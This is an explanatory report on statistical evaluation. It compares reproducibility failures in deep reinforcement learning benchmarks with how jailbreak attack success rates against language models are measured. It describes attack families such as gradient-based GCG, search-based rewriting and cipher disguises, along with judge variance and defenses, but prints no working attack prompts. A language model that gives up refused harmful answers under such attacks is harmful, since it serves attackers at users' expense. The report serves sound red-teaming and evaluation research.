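# What deep reinforcement learning's reproducibility problems teach the evaluation of jailbreak attacks and defenses

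## What do a reinforcement learning score and a jailbreak success rate measure, and where does chance enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers test methods in both areas in much the same way, by running a program that makes random choices and reporting how well it did as a single number. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups showed that many such numbers in deep reinforcement learning could not be distinguished from chance, and they built statistical tools to account for it. Papers on jailbreak attacks and defenses often rely on one number from one run. Whether the same problem and remedies apply depends on what each number averages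 over and what would change if someone reran the experiment.

### What a reinforcement learning score averages over

In reinforcement learning an agent, meaning the program that learns, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes the cycle. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Its goal is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards discounted:

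$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, $r_2$ the reward for the one after it, and so on, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent is not given the right action, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy or estimates how good each action is, and training adjusts the network's weights.

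Researchers compare reinforcement learning methods on standard benchmark tasks, such as Atari video games and simulated bodies that have to learn to move, among them Hopper and HalfCheetah. A typical result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) is 1939 ± 140 for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a common training method, on HalfCheetah. The score comes from five complete training runs of two million time steps each. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The researchers averaged the returns of the last 100 episodes in each run, then averaged the five results. The 140 is a standard error, a term explained below.

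A run is one complete execution of a training procedure under one random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Training again with a different seed repeats the experiment with different random choices.

Where a benchmark has many tasks, a further average comes on top. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They took a run's score on a game to be its average return over 100 episodes played after training, rescaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. With $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$, the mean score over $M$ tasks and $N$ runs is

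$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_{m,n}\right).$$

The 100 test episodes give a good estimate of how well one trained agent performs, but almost no information about how well the next agent from the same procedure would perform. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains this distinction by comparing an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Papers nearly always make claims about algorithms, and for such a claim, a run with 100 test episodes is still one observation.

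### What an attack success rate counts

Jailbreak research has its own benchmarks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 behaviors, each of them one harmful request, in categories that run from cybercrime to misinformation. An attack turns a behavior into an input for the target model, and the model responds. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge is usually a classifier or a second language model, since human graders cost too much at this scale. The attack success rate (ASR) over $n$ behaviors is

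$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i, b_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the model's response for behavior $b_i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge rules it a harmful answer to that behavior and 0 if not. The name is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the rate reflects the share of goals an attacker reaches, not the share of attempts that work. An attack that fails many times on a behavior and then gets through once may still earn full credit for it.

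A defense is anything meant to lower this rate. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish system-level defenses, such as input and output filters, from model-level defenses, which change the model itself, for instance through further safety training.

Most attacks in this report are either gradient-based or search-based. A gradient-based attack needs access to the model's internals. It uses the model's derivatives to estimate which changes to the input would make a compliant answer more probable, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). A search-based attack can work from the model's responses alone. It tries inputs and keeps or revises the most promising ones, using repeated sampling, genetic search or a second language model to rewrite them.

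*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) lists another family of attacks, which disguise the request with a cipher or another transformation. When the transformation is fixed, the attack involves no search, so chance enters only through the model's response and the judge.

### Where chance enters

Chance enters at several points in a single training run on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The program initializes the neural network with random weights. During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action to explore. The environment can be random too. A newer version of the Atari benchmark ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats its previous action. The program learns from minibatches, which are small random samples of the agent's stored experience. The graphics processor (GPU) that does the arithmetic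 may also produce slightly different rounding errors each time.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources one by one. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, in which they controlled every random choice, and five runs on Breakout gave identical scores. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final score, as a share of its mean, was 7% for minibatches, 12% for the GPU, 17% for exploration, 38% for the environment and 44% for the initial weights.

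Five runs on one game were too few for Nagarajan and colleagues to establish that initial weights matter more than exploration. The experiment does show that one source of randomness is enough to make results differ between runs. A small difference, even a rounding error, leads to a different action, which gives the agent different experience to learn from, which makes the next difference larger.

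Runs with the same seed can therefore still give different results. Agarwal and colleagues warn that setting a seed may not control GPU effects, and Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines. Morin and Willetts (2020) found in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* that, in image classification, the GPU caused more of the variation between training runs than the initial weights or the minibatch order did.

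In a run of a jailbreak attack, the program may pick its starting point at random. At each step it samples candidate changes, because there are too many to try them all. The target language model then writes its response by drawing each next piece of text from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable piece, which researchers call greedy decoding.

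Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding, which should remove this source of chance. However, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that some models still varied at temperature zero. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also object that greedy decoding is less realistic, because chatbots in actual use sample their responses.

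The judge comes last, and if it is a language model at a temperature above zero, it can give the same response different verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and three are borderline, with each borderline response having an even chance of being judged harmful. The ASR can then fall anywhere from 70% to 100% for the same attack and the same responses. Its expected value is 85%, and each extreme has a one in eight chance. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed does not always remove this variation when the model runs on someone else's servers. The notes on the benchmark JailbreakBench in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describe the GPT-4 judge as non-deterministic even with a fixed seed, though they describe GPU effects on local models as usually negligible and put the differences from using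 a hosting service at 1 to 3 percentage points at most.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how much of the variation comes from the attack and how much from the judge. The researchers ran a search against an undefended model under three seeds and recorded which behaviors it broke each time. The correlation between two such records, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, averaged 0.62. When they graded identical responses twice, the correlation was 0.93, so in this setup most of the disagreement came from the search. The overall ASR can vary less than the set of broken behaviors, because a behavior lost in one run may be offset by another gained.

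A defense adds more chance because it has to be trained, and the result depends on the order of the data, the GPU and the random initial weights of any new parts of the network. Some defenses, including one that Mazeika and colleagues propose, train the model against attacks, so chance in those attacks also affects the finished model. Evaluating the defense then brings in every source of chance in an attack run again.

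| Stage | Reinforcement learning run | Attack run | Training run of a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Random initial weights | Random starting point | Random weights in any new parts |
| Choices along the way | Exploration; minibatches | Sampling of candidates | Order of the training data |
| Reaction from outside | Random environment | The model's sampled response | Luck of any attacks used in training |
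| Scoring | Usually none: the task computes the reward by rule | The judge's verdict | The judge's verdict, in the later attack run |
| Hardware | GPU rounding | GPU rounding | GPU rounding |

The lists match well, with two differences that matter for the statistics. First, reinforcement learning benchmarks have no judge that might score the same output differently on a second pass, because the game computes the score. Second, the number of results that share the same luck varies. An attack on 150 behaviors often consists of 150 separate searches, so good and bad luck should partly cancel across them. When a defense comes from one training run, the luck of that run affects the results on all 150 behaviors. The same is true of an attack that optimizes a single input for the whole benchmark. In this respect, a defense is more like a reinforcement learning agent than a typical attack is.

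### How far off a single number can be

If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first did better in that experiment. Calling it the better attack makes a claim about behaviors and runs that nobody has tried. Chouldechova and colleagues write that researchers use estimates, the numbers they observed, to compare estimands, the exact quantities they set out to learn. A point estimate is a single reported number with no statement of how far it may lie from its estimand.

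Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 behaviors. The standard deviation describes how much individual outcomes spread. For yes-or-no outcomes with success rate $p$ it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, here 0.5, and testing more behaviors does not make it shrink. The standard error describes how much the average would move if the researchers repeated the whole study, and it does shrink:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 0.041.$$

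A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. It extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the estimate. For this same example, Beyer and colleagues get an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, which is wide enough to cover many of the differences that papers treat as progress. A benchmark would need 600 behaviors to halve that width.

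The interval also assumes no variation between runs. Beyer and colleagues compute it for a model that always responds in the same way, so chance enters only through which behaviors ended up in the benchmark. The same formula still holds if chance affects each behavior separately, because a lucky success is counted like any other. But chance can also affect all behaviors at once, for example when the same defense is trained a second time. A count of 75 successes out of 150 doesn't include that variation, so the interval should be wider, and estimating how much wider requires more runs.

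With few runs, a 95% interval must extend more than two standard errors on either side of the mean, because the spread is itself estimated from those runs. Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier as 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for a thousand, assuming that scores roughly follow a bell curve. For five runs it is 2.78, so the HalfCheetah entry of 1939 ± 140 corresponds to an interval from about 1550 to 2330, much wider than a reader might assume from the "± 140".

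All of this concerns variance, the scatter that chance produces from one repetition to the next, and averaging over more repetitions reduces its effect. Bias is an error in the same direction every time, so repetition doesn't reduce it. A judge can contribute both. Its verdict on a borderline response may change from call to call, which is variance, and a majority vote over several calls will help. It may also reliably mistake a certain style of harmless answer for a harmful one. That is bias, and setting the judge's temperature to zero makes the error more consistent without correcting it.

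Chouldechova and colleagues work out how large the effect can be. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. Testing more behaviors and doing more runs would shrink the intervals around 46% and 60%, which would make the 14-point difference look more certain even though the systems are equally safe.

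## What went wrong in deep reinforcement learning, and how was it shown?

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) compared an algorithm with itself to find out how large a difference between two algorithms could come from random seeds alone.

### One algorithm, two learning curves

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" tuned TRPO's settings, then trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. It randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, which plot return against training time. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

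A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups had the same true mean. On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, a difference that would occur fairly often by chance.

Henderson and colleagues, whose team shared several members with that of Islam and colleagues, reported the same HalfCheetah comparison with identical values of t and p, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The p-value deserves little weight. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so no random split can be rarer than one in 126, or about 0.008. The lower p-value they reported depends on the assumptions of the t-test and on averaging the test over the whole length of training. And because Islam and colleagues set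 out to learn whether such a split was possible, their result doesn't show how often one would occur.

A year later, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gave a second example, meant for teaching. It compared two algorithms with the same true performance on HalfCheetah, using five runs each. The test gave p = 0.031 and a 95% confidence interval of 259 to 1564 points for the difference, so by the usual standard one algorithm would have been declared better. Even a correct test at the 5% level will produce a false alarm like this in one of every 20 comparisons between equal algorithms, on average, and a paper that compares algorithms on ten tasks has ten chances of getting one.

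### Gaps that more seeds would not close

Henderson and colleagues also varied things other than the seed. Researchers could get TRPO from its inventors' original code, from a library called rllab, or from OpenAI's Baselines collection. Henderson and colleagues ran all three with the same settings, five runs each:

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
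| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

The Baselines version of TRPO had the lowest average score on HalfCheetah and the highest on Hopper. The gap of more than 1,700 points on HalfCheetah is far larger than the standard errors, so extra runs would only measure it more precisely. A new method that scores 1,000 on HalfCheetah would beat two versions of TRPO but not the third. Henderson and colleagues add that publications often leave out the implementation details behind such gaps.

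Network size could matter even more. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO, averaged 2790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The original TRPO code did slightly better on the same task with the larger network, so large networks aren't bad in general. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a bigger network may need other settings changed.

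They got similarly erratic results from reward scaling, multiplying every reward by a constant before training. Users of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another common method, often set the constant to 0.1. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01, and the effect of scaling differed between tasks. Islam and colleagues got higher returns on HalfCheetah without scaling, although two earlier papers had reported that 0.1 worked best.

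The ranking of two algorithms could also depend on which task a paper reported. In Henderson and colleagues' runs, DDPG beat TRPO on HalfCheetah by 5037 to 1255, but TRPO beat DDPG on Swimmer, another simulated body, by 214 to 31.

### Reporting only the best runs

Henderson and colleagues looked up how many runs seven well-known papers had averaged. Four had averaged three or five runs, and one had averaged between three and nine. The other two had averaged only their best runs; one used the top five and the other used the top two or three.

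The top-five entry is *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced a widely used family of algorithms. For part of that study, the researchers trained 50 models for each algorithm and game, each with its own learning rate and random initial weights. They concluded that the methods were robust because a range of learning rates usually gave good scores. The full set of 50 is good evidence of how often training works, but an average of the top five measures how well training can go, which always makes the results look better.

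Islam and colleagues also noticed that some public codebases, including one they used, contained routines to search for the best random seed. This doesn't show that any published result relied on such a search.

In the first row of the table, a standard error of 140 over five runs implies a standard deviation between runs of 140 × √5, or about 313 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. By this rough estimate, reporting only the best run would raise the score by about 360 points, or 19%, with no change to the algorithm.

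Some researchers defend the practice on the grounds that a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this describes a different algorithm, which consists of N training runs followed by a selection. One best-of-N result is a single run of that algorithm, so anyone who wants to know its typical performance has to repeat the whole procedure several times. (The same question arises for jailbreak attacks that get several attempts.)

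Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) point out in *Let's Play Again* that picking the maximum also favors erratic agents, since the more erratic of two agents with the same average is more likely to produce the top score. This bias grows with the number of agents compared and shrinks as each one plays more test games.

### How much one trained agent varies

Clary and colleagues tested how much agents' performance varies after training. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each of the 150 resulting agents play 100 games with no further learning.

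The mean often described the distribution of scores poorly. On Q\*bert, an algorithm called A2C had a mean of 2425 with a standard error of 54, yet its scores formed two separate clusters, and 2425 was among the values A2C produced least often. On Breakout, PPO's scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, so the reported 209.3 ± 3.2 gave little indication of the next game's score.

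In one case that Clary and colleagues highlight, all ten seeds produced agents with much the same spread of scores. Someone who tested each agent on only a few games would have seen ten different averages and blamed the seeds, although most of the variation was between games played by the same agent. Playing more test games reduces this variation and takes far less compute than training more agents. On Space Invaders, however, the two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents, so the seed did matter there.

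### The Atari 100k re-evaluation

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether published rankings would hold with many more runs, which none of these experiments had done. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play on each game. Most papers using the benchmark had reported results from three or five runs.

Agarwal and colleagues chose five influential algorithms, all of which build on Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning:

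- DER and OTR, versions of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data
- CURL, which adds an extra training task to help the network interpret images
- DrQ, which averages its value estimates over slightly altered copies of each image
- SPR, which also learns to predict its own future internal representations

They trained each algorithm 100 times on every game. Including a variant of DrQ and another 100 runs per game of DER, this came to 18,200 training runs, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

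Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median score across games, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Agarwal and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of runs from their hundred, each as large as the set in the original paper, and computed the median for each set. These medians show the range of results the original researchers could have gotten by chance. Several published medians were far above or below the average of the resampled ones.

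The next table compares the published medians with those from 100 runs. The published values come from the papers that introduced DrQ (*Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, 2020), CURL (*CURL*, 2020) and SPR (*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, 2020). *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) lists the 100-run medians.

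| Algorithm | Published median | Runs behind it | Median from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.161 | 5 | 0.189 |
| CURL | 0.175 | 20 | 0.092 |
| DrQ | 0.268 | 5 | 0.313 (variant) |
| SPR | 0.415 | 10 | 0.396 |

Luck does not explain all of the difference between the published scores and those Agarwal and colleagues obtained. They rewrote DER and changed one of its settings, and their DrQ variant uses standard exploration settings, unlike the original. Their score for SPR was close to the published one.

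CURL's score fell by almost half, to below that of DER, the algorithm it was meant to improve on. *CURL* had reported a higher score than DER on 19 of the 26 games, but in the 100-run averages that Robine and colleagues print, CURL is ahead on 11. CURL's published lead came from bias in the scoring. Its researchers had evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest result, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result. Luck in the seeds can't be the main explanation for CURL's drop, since its published score was already based on 20 runs.

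Agarwal and colleagues traced much of another algorithm's lead, that of SUNRISE over DER, to a similar cause. SUNRISE's developers had tried eight settings with three runs each and kept the best setting separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by running DER with eight values of a dummy setting that had no effect on the program. The eight groups of runs differed only by chance, but choosing the best group for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage over DER.

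The problem in comparing DER with OTR was closer to simply having too few runs. Their published medians, each from five runs, were 0.161 for DER and 0.204 for OTR. These put OTR ahead, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better.

The median itself caused some of the trouble. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th highest game scores, so a few games can decide it, as the SPR paper had warned. Chance also affects which games land in the middle, so medians from small sets of runs do not average out to the median from a large set. For SPR, the average five-run median differed from the 100-run median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over the DrQ variant. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They also proposed other summary statistics that need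 fewer runs.

They also reanalyzed existing runs on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. For a number of claimed improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the algorithm reported as better had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the other on a randomly chosen game. For one pair, the chance was 40% to 50%.

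### Why few runs look like progress

Suppose two research groups each train the same algorithm five times on HalfCheetah, and scores vary between runs with the standard deviation of 313 points given earlier. In half of such pairs, the two groups' averages will differ by more than about 130 points, or 7%. If one group has made a change that has no effect on performance, it still has an even chance of coming out ahead and a one in four chance of leading by more than 7%.

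Publication makes this worse. If ten groups each test a useless change with five runs, the best of the ten averages will be about 215 points above the true score on average, an apparent gain of 11%. The group that got it is the most likely to write a paper. This can happen without anyone hiding a result, because the other nine groups have nothing to announce. The reverse error is harder to notice. Agarwal and colleagues warn that researchers may drop a good method because its few runs were unlucky.

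These figures are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which is often wrong. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another algorithm 100 times on each of 59 tasks. About 68% of the resulting sets of scores departed significantly from a bell curve. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed. At that rate, a set of five runs will include no failures about 17% of the time and three or more about 16% of the time. Two groups that each ran PPO five times could therefore honestly report different results, one that it is reliable and the other that it usually fails.

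Part of a new method's lead may come from its developers tuning it more carefully than the baselines. Islam and colleagues found that TRPO and DDPG did best on HalfCheetah with a network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, but two papers that used these methods as baselines had not used that network.

Variation between random seeds makes small gains the hardest to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to further training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, comparing two methods takes 16 runs of each to establish a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. According to the guide, many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

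Researchers evaluate algorithms on only a few training runs mainly because more runs would take too much compute. According to Agarwal and colleagues, small numbers of runs became normal as researchers moved to more demanding benchmarks. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

### How much of the progress was real

Agarwal and colleagues could not establish that the algorithm SPR was better than DER with five to 15 runs, but the advantage became clear with more runs. Too few runs can hide a real improvement as well as produce a false one, and overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two algorithms are equal.

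Tanaka and Mahmood provide stronger evidence. They trained Rainbow and DQN, the original deep Q-learning algorithm, 100 times each on five Atari games. Averaged across the games, a Rainbow run at the 5th percentile scored 49% of the scale, while a DQN run at the 95th percentile scored 28%. Almost any pair of runs would show an improvement that large. However, Rainbow was hardly more consistent than DQN, with 14 points between its 5th and 95th percentiles compared with 17 for DQN.

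The three versions of TRPO and the scoring of CURL show that seeds were not the only problem. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) adds that, in games that generate their own levels, a run's score also depends on which maps the researchers happen to test it on. Using more seeds doesn't make up for an unlucky choice of maps, or vice versa.

Five runs are still common, though many papers now report an interval with the average. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces an algorithm of that name, does so for its Atari 100k results. Its five-run average for SPR on the game BankHeist is 180, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. Agarwal and colleagues' hundred runs of SPR on that game had averaged 345, which is nearly twice as high but still inside the interval.

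## Which statistical tools did reinforcement learning adopt, and how do they work?

Two of the papers that documented these problems also proposed many of the remedies. Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to get reliable results from three to ten runs per task, since few groups can run more, and released free software that implements their methods. Colas and colleagues addressed the earlier question of how many seeds to run.

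Suppose a research group trains an algorithm four times on each of two tasks and puts the scores on the usual scale, where 1 is human level:

| Task | Scores of the four runs |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0 |

One exceptional run raises the mean of the eight scores to 0.85, which is higher than any of the other seven. Outliers also raise the mean on real benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues found that two algorithms scored more than 50 on the Atari game James Bond. On a benchmark of 55 games, one such score adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level would.

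### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. To compute it, a researcher pools the runs from all tasks, sorts them, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With $K$ pooled scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$, and $k$ equal to $K/4$ rounded down,

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K-k} x_{(j)}.$$

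In the example, $K$ is 8 and $k$ is 2. Dropping 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 4.0 leaves 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the IQM is 0.45.

The median of the eight scores is also 0.45, but it depends only on the two scores in the middle. If the run that scored 0.3 had scored 0 instead, the median would stay at 0.45 and the IQM would fall to 0.425. The median across games, the usual summary in Atari papers, is even worse because an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering the median.

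The IQM also needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of runs of the algorithm SPR after raising every score in one set by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 to establish a 10% one, while the IQM required far fewer. The IQM was also less biased, because SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs and its expected IQM by only 0.006.

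However, the IQM leaves out the worst runs as well as the best. If the 0.1 in the example were −50, the IQM would still be 0.45. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures of deep Q-learning (DQN) in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, some agents flew off and never came back. Dropping such runs hides a fault in the algorithm. On the pendulum task where Tanaka and Mahmood saw 30% of PPO runs fail, the IQM would remove most of the failures, and the rest would make up only about 10% of the remaining runs.

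Patterson and colleagues add that the IQM's designers meant it for collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games can distort an average. Even there, the IQM can be hard to interpret. In the example, every score on task A is lower than every score on task B, so the IQM averages the two best runs on A and the two worst on B. When tasks differ more than runs do, dropping the top and bottom quarters of runs mostly removes the easiest and hardest tasks. For readers who care about the hard cases, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which is 0.15 here.

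### The stratified bootstrap

An IQM of 0.45 is still a point estimate. To see how much it would vary, the group would ideally repeat the whole study thousands of times. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing new samples from the runs the group already has. It is stratified when the draws for each task come only from that task's runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the study had, with replacement, so that a run can come up more than once or not at all.
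2. Pool the drawn runs and compute the IQM.
3. Repeat many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 resamples.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% percentile interval.

One resample of the example might look like this:

| Task | Original runs | Resample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0 | 0.5, 0.6, 4.0, 4.0 |

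The resample omits 0.3 and 0.7 and contains 0.2 and 4.0 twice each. Dropping its two lowest and two highest scores gives an IQM of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.425, close to the original 0.45. Its mean is 1.25, up from 0.85.

This example is small enough to work out all 65,536 equally likely resamples. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 1.33 for the IQM and from 0.38 to 1.70 for the mean. The IQM's upper limit is so high because, in about 5% of resamples, at least three of the four draws for task B are the 4.0, so dropping the two highest scores doesn't remove it. With only four runs on task B, the group can't tell whether 4.0 is a freak result or a score the algorithm gets a quarter of the time.

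Stratifying keeps the mix of tasks fixed. If the group drew eight runs from the whole pool, some resamples would contain six runs of the easier task, which could never happen if the study were repeated. Researchers can also resample the tasks themselves. The interval then covers how the algorithm might do on a different set of similar tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues found it was much wider.

When two algorithms' confidence intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference between them. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, the interval for their DrQ variant's median gain over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, so the gain was probably real. The interval for SPR's gain over the DrQ variant was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs were too few to tell which was better.

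The interval for a difference can be narrower if both algorithms use the same seeds. The researcher subtracts one score from the other for each seed and computes an interval for the average difference. Patterson and colleagues recommend this because luck that both runs share, such as a difficult starting position, cancels out. They also advise giving the agent and the environment separate random number generators, so that a change to the agent doesn't alter the environment's random events. The benefit depends on how similar runs with the same seed are. Agarwal and colleagues repeated 100 runs of DER on Atari 100k with identical seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, so pairing would have helped little there.

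### When the interval is too narrow

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether 95% bootstrap intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. They treated the result of their 200 runs of DER per game as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of those runs, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that value. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and about right with ten.

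Those ten runs per game add up to 260 scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that a bootstrap interval for the average score on a single game needs at least 20 to 30 runs. Colas and colleagues also advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. They repeatedly split runs of one algorithm into two groups and tested for a difference, so every significant result was a false alarm. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

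Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set the minimum much higher, at 100 runs per task. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small tasks about 334,000 times each, then tested the intervals on samples from those runs. Their criteria may explain part of the disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues. They counted a failure if the interval for even one algorithm missed, and they measured each algorithm relative to the others, whose averages also had to be estimated. They also used the mean, which, unlike the IQM, includes the worst runs.

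A bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that are already in the sample. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of DQN runs on a simple navigation task fail badly. A sample of ten runs will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and then no resample will contain any either. The resulting interval will be narrow and too high. If all runs succeed, the bootstrap interval for the success rate has no width. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) avoids this by using the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. When all 50 of its training runs succeed, the interval for the true success rate is 92.9% to 100%.

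For a single task with few runs, a t-interval is often better. With $n$ runs, mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_n$ is the multiplier that grows as the number of runs shrinks. The bootstrap has no such correction for small samples. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default and the t-interval when the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The difficulty is that three or five scores give little indication of whether they do. A t-interval can also fail when bad runs are rare, and four of the intervals that Patterson and colleagues computed from ten DQN runs missed the true mean. A more cautious method did contain it, but needed up to 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

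It is easy to use the wrong multiplier when computing a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports 95% intervals, citing earlier advice on reinforcement learning, but its formula uses 1.96 regardless of the number of runs. With five runs, the correct multiplier is 2.78. An interval based on 1.96 would be 30% too narrow and, even if the scores were normally distributed, would contain the true mean only about 88% of the time.

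### Performance profiles and the optimality gap

A performance profile shows all the scores at once. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored above it. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$,

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } x_{m,n} > \tau}{MN}.$$

In the example, five of the eight runs score above 0.35, so the profile is 62.5% at that threshold. Only one run scores above 1, so the profile is 12.5% there and stays at that level until 4.0. The exceptional run appears as a long, low tail and can change the curve's height by at most 12.5 percentage points.

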